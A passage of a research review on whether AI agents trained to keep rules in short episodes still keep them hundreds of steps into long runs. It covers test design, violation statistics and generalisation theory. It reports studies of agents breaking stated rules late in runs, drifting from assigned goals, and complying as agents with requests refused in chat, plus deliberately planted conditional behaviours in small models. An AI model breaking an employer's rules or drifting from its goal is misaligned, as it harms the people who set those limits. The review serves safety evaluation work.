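# Whether rule adherence trained on short agent episodes holds over long trajectories

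## What are agents, rules and training episodes, and what is in question?

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or running a command, gets the result back and chooses again, until the task is over. People who put agents to work usually attach rules to the job. A rule is a stated limit on how the agent may do its task, one it should keep even at a cost to the task. Developers train models to put such rules first, largely through brief practice scenarios, and customers then set the same models to work for hundreds of steps at a stretch. (A step is one action together with its result. The whole sequence of steps, from the start of a task to its end, is a trajectory or run.)

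Suppose an employer has told an office agent never to email anyone outside the company. The agent's developer trained it to follow rules like this in ten-step scenarios, but its current job takes 300 steps. It has to update the delivery schedule for several dozen parts orders, and around step 250 it finds that one delivery date is missing. The supplier's address is in an old email thread, and the agent could get the date by sending a two-line message.

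A careful employer would set up the mail server to enforce this rule by rejecting outside addresses. The example stands in for the many rules that no filter can fully enforce, such as "don't pass on confidential details to people who have no need of them". Compliance with those rules depends a good deal on what the agent chooses to do.

### The loop and the context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program that runs the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model's reply either ends the turn or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt without changing the earlier text, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. At step 250, the model's only information about the job is the text it receives at that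 step.

That text is the context. It grows as the agent works, because tool results, the model's own reasoning and user messages accumulate (He, 2026, *Context engineering*). Every model has a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls can reach it.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary and the agent continues from there. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, describe this as routine in current agent software, which often compacts long before the limit. They cite advice from the AI company Anthropic to compact at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens on complex tasks, and as early as 5,000 to 20,000 on some others.

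Some round figures give the scale. Suppose each step of the office agent adds 500 tokens. A ten-step scenario then comes to 5,000 tokens and never needs compaction. The 300-step job produces 150,000. If the program compacts at 50,000 tokens and each summary takes up 5,000, compaction happens after steps 100, 190 and 280. (The figures are invented, and one long document could add more than 500 tokens by itself.)

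### How training scores an episode

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task in a practice environment, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is a training episode, and its horizon, $H$, is the maximum number of steps allowed.

Write $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action the agent takes there, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$ for the probability that the model chooses that action. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. If $R$ is the score of a whole episode, training looks for weights that raise the expected score. A basic way of doing that, the policy gradient, shifts the weights in the direction

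$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

where $b$ is a baseline, often the average score over several attempts at the same scenario. Every action in a better-than-average episode gets a push towards being more probable in the context where it occurred. Every action in a worse-than-average episode gets a push the other way.

To teach an agent to put rules before the task, the developer builds a scenario with a conflict point, a step where breaking a rule would help with the task. For the office agent, the instructions include the email rule, and a user asks for one delivery date by noon. The mailbox, order files and staff directory are simulated. None contains the date, but the mailbox contains the supplier's address. By step 8 the agent has looked in the obvious places. It can write to the supplier, ask a colleague in purchasing, or report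 that the date is missing. A few lines of code can check whether any message left the company and whether the schedule has the right date.

Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a finished schedule and subtracts 2 for an outside email. The model makes eight attempts. In three, it emails the supplier and finishes the schedule, scoring −1 each time. In four, it reports the gap and scores 0. In one, it asks purchasing, gets the date and scores 1. The average score, −0.25, is the baseline. The attempts with outside emails are 0.75 below it, the honest reports are 0.25 above it, and the attempt that asked purchasing is 1.25 above it. If this is repeated over many scenarios with different rules and tasks, the model should come to treat stated rules as binding in general.

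The size of the penalty determines whether the agent learns to put the rule ahead of the task. If the grader had taken off only half a point, an outside email that finished the job would have scored 0.5 and an honest report would have scored 0, so the same procedure would have taught the agent to break the rule whenever it got stuck. Real training is much more elaborate but has a similar aim. For example, OpenAI describes its IH-Challenge as training models to prioritise trusted instructions.

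The sum in the formula stops at $H$. With ten-step scenarios, every context that contributes to the update is at most ten steps deep, is about 5,000 tokens long at most, and contains no summaries. The score does not directly constrain what the model does with the context at step 250. Training will still affect behaviour there, because the same weights produce the action in every context, but the formula does not determine how much or in which direction.

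### What has changed by step 250

The office agent appears to face the same conflict at step 250 as it did at step 8 of its training. The rule, the missing date and the supplier's address have not changed, but the circumstances differ in four ways: distance from the rule, accumulated pressure, the agent's own record, and compaction.

Distance is the easiest to measure. About 3,500 tokens separated the rule from the conflict point in the scenario. In the long job, the gap is close to 125,000 tokens without compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, though some decline more gently than others. It attributes this partly to training data in which short sequences are more common than long ones. An agent can recall a rule and still break it, but it has little chance of following a rule it can't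 recall.

Goal pressure is anything that makes breaking a rule more useful or more tempting for the task, such as a deadline, a blocked route or an insistent message. A ten-step scenario has room for one or two of these. By step 250, the user may have asked for the schedule four times, purchasing may have failed to answer twice, and the rest of the work may be waiting on this one date. Messages do build up this way in real deployments. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that took 28.7 hours to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. During the run, the surrounding program sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going. The reminders contained no request to break a rule, but there were more of them than a ten-step scenario could hold.

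The agent's context also contains a record of its own past actions. Because a language model's basic training is in continuing text, it may treat those actions as a pattern to continue. Suppose that at step 120 the agent forwarded a file to a colleague's private address, which was arguably a breach, and nobody objected. With that episode in its context, the agent may be more likely to do something similar again. The record can also encourage compliance. An agent that has already turned down five chances to write to suppliers has five examples of turning them down in its context. In a ten-step scenario there is hardly any record of either sort.

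Finally, by step 250 the program has compacted the context twice. Compaction may have kept the rule intact, made it vaguer ("keep correspondence internal where possible"), or dropped it. In a real coding run described by Chen and colleagues, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent followed it and broke the code. Whether a rule survives probably depends a good deal on where it is placed. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, compaction replaces the list of messages and tool results, while the standing instructions are sent in a separate field. A rule in that field should survive word for word, but a rule the user typed in an opening message is condensed along with the other messages.

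These differences interact. For example, compaction can shorten the distance between a rule and the point where it is tested. If the email rule is in the protected instructions, then after two compactions it is only about 35,000 tokens from the conflict at step 250, instead of 125,000. Compaction may therefore help the agent follow a rule that it leaves intact, but make the agent much less likely to follow a rule that it alters or drops. An experimenter who only makes runs longer changes all four things at once, so a fall in adherence will be hard to attribute to any one of them.

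### A rule in the context, a priority in the weights

The office agent's email rule exists only as text. The employer wrote it into the instructions, and the agent has it for just as long as the context holds it. What training put into the weights is more general, a disposition to let stated rules outrank the task. Keeping the rule at step 250 takes both. (Some limits need no text at all, because developers train them in directly; a refusal to help build weapons is the standard example. No summary can delete one of those.)

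The text and the disposition can fail separately. If a summary has dropped the rule, even a model with a flawless disposition may email the supplier, because nothing in its context forbids it. The disposition has failed if the rule is still in the context and the agent can quote it on request, but emails the supplier anyway. An observer who sees only the email cannot tell which failure occurred. A rough test is to repeat the rule word for word just before the conflict point. If the breaches stop, the text was at least part of the problem, and if they continue, the disposition is more likely at fault. The test is only rough because repeating the rule also makes it recent and prominent, and a stronger disposition might not have needed the reminder.

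Anthropic writes in *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to an office product much like the agent in the example, that the model applies a user's context and preferences throughout tasks lasting days, while earlier models "may have lost track over long stretches and needed reminding". If reminding was enough, the older models' trouble was mostly with keeping track of the text. But unlike the email rule, a preference about how to lay out a report rarely keeps an agent from its goal.

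In ordinary use, an agent's weights stay fixed throughout a run and only its context changes, so a trained priority cannot literally "wear off" in the weights. If an agent with the rule in plain view reliably keeps it at step 8 and breaks it at step 250, then its disposition to follow the rule was narrower from the start than the training scenarios suggested. The disposition covered short, fresh contexts, and nobody had tested it on any others.

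### The question, and why it arises now

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes models that may act autonomously "over hours, days, or even weeks". It also reports that the company paused internal use of one such model after failures that OpenAI's tests had missed.

Elapsed time can exaggerate the length of a run. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price and another three weeks for the goods, and works only in short bursts in between. The agents in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) are also inactive most of the time. They wake for an event, do some work and save information for the next time, so a rule has to survive in whatever they reload. The Fermat team's 28.7 hours cover a thousand agents working in parallel, so we can't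 tell from that figure how many steps any one agent took. Steps are a better unit for comparing a long run with a training episode, though tokens also matter when measuring distance.

The question is whether a priority trained at one horizon persists at a longer one that was absent from training. If the office agent reliably keeps the email rule at step 8 of a ten-step scenario, is it as likely to keep it when the same conflict arises at step 250 of 300? Direct evidence requires a model that is known to have been trained on short episodes and was then tested on longer runs. Long tests of finished commercial models are much easier to find. They can show that an agent breaks rules late in a run, but where the developer has not disclosed the length of the training episodes, they cannot show whether short training was the reason.

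## How can a weakening rule be told apart from more chances to break it?

Long runs will usually contain more violations than short ones even if the agent's adherence never weakens, because they offer more chances to break the rule. Suppose the office agent has a one in a thousand chance of emailing an outsider each time an email would help. Over ten such conflict points, it will almost always follow the rule. Over 300, it will break the rule in about a quarter of runs, although it is as reliable at the last conflict point as at the first.

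Write $h_k$ for the violation rate at the $k$-th conflict point, meaning the chance that the agent breaks the rule there if it has not broken it before. A run with $n$ conflict points then stays clean with probability

$$P(\text{clean run}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-h_k)$$

The formula holds even when conflict points influence one another, because $h_k$ covers only runs that have not yet broken the rule. More chances to break the rule increase $n$, while a weakening rule makes $h_k$ rise with $k$. Either change lowers the product, so we can't tell which one occurred by counting broken runs.

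Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, use the same rate but count it per safety-critical opportunity instead of per turn. They prove that if the rate never drops below some value $\epsilon > 0$, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the rule doesn't weaken. The chance stays below that limit only if the rate shrinks fast enough. For example, an agent that starts at 0.1% and halves its rate at every opportunity has less than a 0.2% chance of ever breaking the rule.

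### Two models with the same long-run record

Two hypothetical models each face 300 conflict points. Model A has a constant violation rate of 0.1%. Model B's rate rises linearly from almost zero at the first point to 0.2% at the last.

| Chance of at least one violation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 conflict points | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| Last 10, if clean until then | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| All 300 | 26% | 26% |

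In a ten-point test, B looks about 27 times safer than A. Over full runs, however, both models fail 26% of the time, and by the end B is the worse of the two. Testing only whole runs would miss that B's adherence is weakening, because it would show only the equal failure rates.

### What a clean short test can prove

Suppose a developer runs 500 ten-point episodes and sees no violations. If the violation rate per point were a constant $h$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-h)^{5000}$, which falls to 5% when $h$ is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. This is the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence. Medical statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing medical trials, recommends it when a trial has recorded no cases of a suspected side effect, and tells reviewers to ask "How many patients were studied and for how long?"

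A model with no failures at 5,000 conflict points could still have a failure rate as high as 0.06% per point, and would then fail about 16% of 300-point runs. That 16% limit holds only if the rate stays constant. Model B would pass the 5,000-point test 83% of the time but fail 26% of its long runs. Model A would pass the test less than 1% of the time, even though it is no worse than Model B over a long run.

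Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of a result under a bad model by its probability under a good one. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all. In Kaur's example, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77 when the bad model has a harm rate of 0.1% and the good one has a rate of 0.05%, which is very weak evidence. The developer's 500 clean episodes give a ratio of 0.83 between Model B and a model that never breaks the rule, so they are even weaker evidence.

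Longer tests avoid the assumption that the failure rate per conflict point is constant. If 59 independent runs of the full 300 conflict points all finish without a violation, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate per run is below 5%, even if the rate per conflict point changes during a run. Getting the same bound from ten-point episodes would take about 1,750 episodes without a violation. Those contain nearly as many conflict points in total, and the developer would still have to assume that the rate never rises.

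### Why success rates at different lengths don't settle it

A natural next step is to measure how often runs of various lengths succeed and compare the decline with what a constant failure rate would predict. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, did this for task success, using data from the evaluation group METR. A constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. With a constant rate, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Model A's half-life for keeping the rule is 693 conflict points. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the constant, independent rate as a useful null model, not a confirmed law.

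Departures from the null model, which assumes a constant failure rate, are hard to interpret. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the null model with 23,392 agent episodes. Qwen3 30B, one of the ten models tested, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so a constant failure rate predicts about 33% success on tasks four times as long. It succeeded on 22.2%, which looks like a rising failure rate. But average success across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, and because the same calculation predicts about 34%, the failure rate appears to fall. The long tasks were also different from the short ones, and nobody knows whether a long task is equivalent to four short ones done in sequence.

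Recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and running the same task at two lengths, help tell a weakening rule apart from more chances to break it. Better curve-fitting does not. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither of the two kinds of curve usually fitted to failure data can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely the curve is measured. This is because tasks differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard ones can flatten the overall curve.

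Zhao tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chains of simple arithmetic. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued. A follow-up traced most of the gap to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. This was arithmetic, with no tools and no rules to break, so the size of the effect won't transfer. But an episode with ten conflict points may still be a poor guide even to the first ten in a job with 300, so the rates in the product formula have to be measured inside long runs.

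### Building a test that isolates weakening

The simplest valid comparison places the same conflict early in some runs and late in others. The office agent finds the delivery date missing at step 8 or at step 250, and the experimenter scores only that point. Each run then has one scored chance to break the rule, so a difference in violation rates between early and late runs can't come from a difference in the number of chances.

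Later steps still differ from earlier ones in other ways, mainly in having a longer context. To separate the effect of length from that of content, the experimenter can fill the intervening steps of some runs with neutral material of equal length. If neutral padding lowers adherence as much as 240 steps of blocked routes and impatient messages, length is enough to explain the drop. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) uses both methods, placing the same request at six depths and adding a padded version for only two of its twelve models.

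Running the agent without the rule shows how often it would comply anyway. This matters most for prohibitions. If an agent never emails suppliers even without a rule against it, its clean record under the rule is not evidence that the rule had any effect. The result is easier to interpret for a positive instruction. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told the coding agent Claude Code to begin every function with a certain comment. Without the instruction, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so the instruction accounts for the compliance in the rest of the study.

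The other half of the comparison is to restate the rule just before the conflict. Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios in four versions, with a short or a long history, and with the safety rule either restated in the latest request or left in the history. GPT-5.5 finished the task by breaking the rule in 1.0% of runs in each of three versions, and in 12.4% when the history was long and the rule was not restated. A long history therefore did GPT-5.5 no measurable harm when the rule was restated. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the rate rose from zero after a short history to 17.5% after a long one, even with the rule restated. It also finished fewer than a third of the long tasks, so more than half of those it did finish with the rule restated involved a violation. A model that often fails to finish can look safer than it is if the score counts all runs equally.

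Scoring each conflict point separately makes a trend visible that a pass or fail for the whole run would hide. McMillan checked 16,050 functions one by one. In the main set of sessions, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% on average with each further function. Whole-session scores would have shown only that about two-thirds of sessions contained an omission, which is unsurprising when many of them involve 15 or more functions. The detailed record also complicates the idea of gradual wear. Among sessions with an omission, the first one typically came at the fourth function, and compliance afterwards was 55%, so much of the loss was early and intermittent. (McMillan noticed the trend during analysis and had not planned to test it, and leaving out a comment gained the agent nothing obvious.)

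Survival analysis, which models the time until an event, suits this kind of record. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to runs of up to 20 steps and estimates the chance of a first lapse separately at each step. A run with no lapse by step 20 counts as surviving at least 20 steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting together where in the run violations occur, how many episodes contain any, and how many steps pass before the first.

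Error bars also need to account for the dependence between actions in the same episode. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested agents on moving files without touching locked ones. They divided violations by the number of attempts that could have been violations, and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole episodes. Treating every attempt as a separate trial would usually have made the results look more certain than they were.

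### Scores that accumulate and scores that let an agent recover

Some experiments measure how far an agent has moved from an assigned goal, with no single rule to break. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a simulated investment fund and a goal such as low emissions. Their main score compares $\phi_e$, the share of the available budget that the agent has invested in line with the goal, with $\phi_b$, the same share in a baseline run without pressure:

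$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Both shares add up everything since scoring began, so an early lapse stays in the score. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use the same simulation but score each step by itself:

$$\text{drift}_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{aligned}_t - \text{misaligned}_t}{\text{total}_t}$$

This measure is 0 when all the money goes toward the goal and 1 when all of it goes against the goal. It returns to 0 if the agent corrects itself.

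Suppose two agents have the same sum to invest in each of 30 quarters. One abandons the goal in quarters 11 to 20 and then returns to it, while the other abandons it only in quarters 21 to 30. Against a perfect baseline, both finish with a cumulative score of 0.33, but the first finishes with a step-by-step score of 0 and the second with 1. The step-by-step score is clearly better for deciding whether adherence weakens late in a run. The cumulative score is closer to a measure of total damage. It also has a small upward bias because it sets negative differences to zero before averaging, so chance variation alone produces some apparent drift.

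Neither score is enough for a strict rule. If the office agent sends a supplier confidential prices and then follows the rule at every later step, its step-by-step score recovers, but the supplier still has the prices. The results should also include the step at which the first violation occurred.

### What else changes late in a run

Violations may rise because later steps are harder. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled their episodes from eight turns to sixteen, the violation rate of Qwen3-8B without written reasoning rose from 22.8% to 28.5%. But the longer episodes contained seven unexplained changes to the locks instead of three, so the agent had more to keep track of. A change in the kind of work can also hide a decline. In McMillan's data, compliance seemed to recover late in some sessions because the agent had moved on to types of file where it complied reliably throughout. On one task,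 its compliance in component files fell from 98% to 66% and then to 14%.

A run may be long because the agent got stuck. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Sorting ordinary runs by length therefore puts stuck agents among the long ones, and stuck agents are under more pressure to cut corners. To avoid this confound, the experimenter has to fix the length in advance. Wang and colleagues also read 95 failed runs in full and found that the original fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through, long before its effects showed. A violation at step 250 may result from a mistake at step 45, such as recording a supplier as a colleague.

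Early failures distort the sample in the opposite direction. Suppose the violation rate per conflict point is a steady 1% in half of a developer's scenarios and 0.1% in the other half. The average rate at the first point is 0.55%. By point 300, about 95% of the runs in the riskier half have already broken the rule and dropped out, and the average among the survivors is 0.16%. The rule appears to grow stronger although the rate hasn't changed in any scenario, and this effect could hide a real weakening.

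An experimenter can prevent the drop-out by writing the history, so that every agent reaches step 250 with the same clean record. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used error-free histories to separate the effect of length from that of a model's own mistakes. If agents keep the rule after a scripted history, that limits the risk in real use only if they are no more likely to break it after any real history than after the scripted one, and the tests don't check this. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) spells out the equivalent assumption for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task in stages, with success at a stage in place of rule-breaking. An agent may treat a scripted past differently from one it produced itself, so some test runs have to go from the first step to the last without a scripted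 history.

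## Why might a priority learned in short episodes hold or fail later?

A ten-step training episode never reaches step 250, so the office agent's behaviour there depends on generalisation, the way behaviour learned in some contexts extends to others. There are reasonable arguments both that the learned priority will hold and that it will fail. Much of the disagreement is about whether the model treats a late conflict as a new kind of situation or as a familiar one preceded by more text.

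### Training corrects only what it visits

A priority learned in short episodes might fail later because training directly corrects behaviour only in the contexts its episodes reach. Late contexts involve long histories, repeated obstacles and sunk effort, which may make them different in ways that matter. The model may also have unwanted tendencies in such contexts, perhaps because it learned from human writing in which plenty of people cut corners when they are nearly done. If both are true, training on short episodes will not have corrected those tendencies where they occur.

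Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found some support for the claim that histories become less familiar as a run goes on. They ran two coding agents, and the stronger model both were trained to imitate, on ten bug-fixing problems and converted the history at each turn into a vector. The gap between the imitators' histories and the stronger model's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising. But the study compared different models rather than short and long runs of one model, and an unfamiliar history need not lead to bad behaviour.

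An agent that learns only from an expert's runs makes mistakes that lead it into situations the expert never faced, and it has no training for those. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) restates the classic result that, in the worst case, imitation error grows with the square of the horizon, but grows only linearly if the learner also trains on situations it reaches itself. Reinforcement learning trains on the agent's own runs, so it avoids much of this problem, but only up to the length of its training episodes.

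He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, make the dependence on coverage exact. They consider a model trained on single operations and then given a task that needs $T$ of them in sequence. Let $\epsilon$ be its average error rate in training, $q(c)$ the share of training contexts of type $c$, and $\mu_t(c)$ the share of that type at step $t$ of a long run that has gone well so far. Then

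$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T\,\epsilon, \qquad C_T = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

The factor $C_T$ is large when long runs contain many contexts that were rare in training. It is at least $T$ if the model can reach every step without a mistake.

The same calculation works for rule-breaking if the chance of a violation depends only on the type of conflict. Suppose conflicts are either "fresh" or "stuck", and only 1% of those in training are stuck. A long run has 100 conflict points, half of them stuck, so $C_T$ is 50/0.01, or 5,000. An agent that breaks the rule at 1% of stuck points and never at fresh ones will have a violation rate of only 0.01% in training, but it will break the rule in about 40% of long runs. If half the conflicts in training had also been stuck, a measured rate of 0.01% would have guaranteed a failure rate of at most 1% in long runs. If stuck conflicts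 never occur in training, the lemma gives no guarantee.

This is a worst case rather than a prediction. In experiments by He and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on either single operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list, or short sequences of them. Training on single operations helped little with sequences, while training on sequences helped with both. That benefit extended to sizes up to 30 after training at 5 to 10, although accuracy on the hardest tasks still fell steeply with size. A ten-step episode is more like a short sequence than a single operation, so the more encouraging result is probably the closer analogy. However, the experiments tested skill and included no rule that the model might have had an incentive to break.

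### Two policies that short episodes cannot tell apart

Suppose one policy obeys any rule stated within the last 5,000 tokens, and another obeys any rule still in the context. In ten-step scenarios of at most 5,000 tokens, the two choose the same action every time. They therefore get the same scores, so no amount of training on those scenarios can favour one over the other based on score. At step 250 of the long job, when the rule is 125,000 tokens back, only the second policy still obeys it.

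*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this kind of ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended objective in unfamiliar conditions. An office agent that completes the schedule perfectly by emailing the supplier would be an example. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to work from 2022.

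In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised model that chooses among several fixed policies, with probabilities that reinforcement learning adjusts. They prove that policies that score below the best die out, and that among policies tied for best, training increases the advantage of whichever was more likely at the start.

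Training can greatly widen an initial difference between policies. Suppose a model starts out following the recent-rule policy in 30% of episodes and the whole-run policy in 20%, and ignores the rule in the other half. Under the equations of Barzdukas and colleagues, by the time training has cut rule-breaking to 1%, the model follows the recent-rule policy in about 82% of episodes and the whole-run policy in 17%. Swapping the two starting shares also swaps the final ones.

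The argument for failure therefore depends on the model already favoring the recent-rule policy before it trains on short episodes. It might, because models recall nearby text more accurately and many instructions in ordinary writing apply only to what comes next. But people who state a rule at the start of a job usually mean it for the whole job, and a model has probably learned this from the large amount of human writing it has read. It's hard to tell which consideration is stronger without running the test.

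Barzdukas and colleagues also built models in which the tie-break goes wrong. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions alone made the model answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled ones, although the questions differed only in their labels.

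Another version used years as labels, with characters that stop answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions fixed each of those years in turn but left accuracy on 2027 at zero. If episode length worked like the year label, adding 50-step episodes would only move the failure from beyond step 10 to beyond step 50. The researchers planted these characters on purpose, so the experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how often they arise naturally.

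### The claim that short training puts little pressure on long contexts

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, apply the argument directly to length. They mainly criticise safety tests that describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do, but they argue that safety training has the same weakness, because the standard methods mostly compare two text answers to one short prompt. They think such training provides "little pressure against undesirable behaviors over long contexts", so they expect those behaviours to be more common in long contexts. They add that when developers do train on many steps, they typically aim to improve capability rather than alignment.

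As evidence, they cite studies in which models refused a harmful request in a chat but carried it out when running as agents. In another study, standard training on human preferences corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and the general size of the gap is unclear.

Most of this evidence concerns the move from chat replies to agents with tools. Ten-step scenarios already include tools, feedback and a sequence of choices, so training on them partly addresses this problem. Going from ten steps to 300 may be easier than going from chat to tools. Still, the evidence shows that good behaviour in one format can fail to appear in another, even when the request is the same.

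### Is safe behaviour harder to generalise than skill?

An agent's skill might carry over to new conditions while its safety does not. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this can happen even when training has worked perfectly, because the relationship between a task and its safe execution is more complicated than that between a task and its execution alone.

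Their theory concerns a simple control problem, in which an agent steers a system whose state changes according to linear equations. A matrix $Q$ specifies the task by setting how heavily to penalise each kind of deviation. For every $Q$ there is a best controller that ignores safety, $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, and a best controller that guards against worst-case disturbances, $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$. The researchers compare the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a change in the input can be magnified in the output. When it is large, two similar tasks may need very different controllers, so examples of one are a poor guide to the other. Under some technical conditions, they prove that

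$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here $A$ describes how the system evolves without actions, $B$ how strongly actions affect it, $R$ how heavily actions are penalized, and $\alpha$ (at most 1) how closely the extremes of those three matrices align.

The fraction has no upper limit, but it can also be less than 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. With the values from one of the simulations ($\|B\| = 0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$, $\alpha = 0.9$), the fraction is 4.9 when $\|A\|$ is 0.05 and 0.6 when $\|A\|$ is 0.4. In the simulations, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe mapping, even where the theorem didn't guarantee it.

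Two further experiments trained a student to imitate a teacher that either followed safety requirements or ignored them. In a quadcopter simulation, the task was to fly to a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another withstood pushes of up to a fifth of the craft's weight. Each student learned from flights to 30 targets and was then tested on ten new ones.

The other experiment used customer-records software. GPT-5.2 was the teacher and Llama-3.2-1B, a far smaller model, was the student. There were 24 kinds of task for training and six for testing. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits.

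| Setting | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The quadcopter figures are squared errors relative to the size of the teacher's action, multiplied by 10,000. On new targets, the student of the cube-avoiding teacher was typically off by about 12% of the control signal, compared with 5% for the student of the teacher that ignored safety. The 25.9% error rate in the customer-records experiment includes any action that doesn't exactly match the teacher's, so it is not a rate of rule-breaking. A correct warning in different words would count as an error, and only the safe teacher had to give these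 warnings.

Slutzky and colleagues vary the task but not the run length. Every quadcopter flight lasts 100 steps, and the customer-records runs average nine or ten, so their results are not direct evidence of what happens at step 250.

The theory doesn't extend easily to length either. It attributes the difficulty to how sharply the right safe action changes when the task changes. Under a flat prohibition like the email rule, the right action doesn't change with length, because the agent should not write to the supplier at step 8 or at step 250. The argument has more force for rules that depend on the history, such as "spend no more than $5,000 in total", where the right action at step 250 depends on every earlier purchase. It also applies when a long job leads the agent into kinds of work that its training never included. The agent may then fail late in the run because the work is new rather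 than because it has taken many steps.

Two details make the office agent's position look better than the student's. The student never saw the safety rules and had to infer them from the teacher's behaviour, whereas the office agent has its rule in writing. And on fresh runs of familiar tasks, the students of safe teachers did about as well as the others in the customer-records experiment, which suggests that new histories alone were not the main problem. (All the students learned by imitation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning might generalise differently.)

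### Why the priority might hold

A model chooses each action afresh from the context, so following a rule for 300 steps takes no sustained effort. The conflict at step 250 has the same essential parts as the one at step 8. If the model responds only to those parts, it has effectively practised the late conflict already.

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for agents that navigate to a goal. An agent acts optimally at any distance if it acts optimally for every goal within a short distance of every starting point, and if it moves towards a distant goal exactly as it would towards a suitable waypoint on the way. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance. Without the waypoint condition, the conclusion can fail abruptly, as they show by constructing agents that are optimal up to horizon $H$ but suboptimal at $H+1$.

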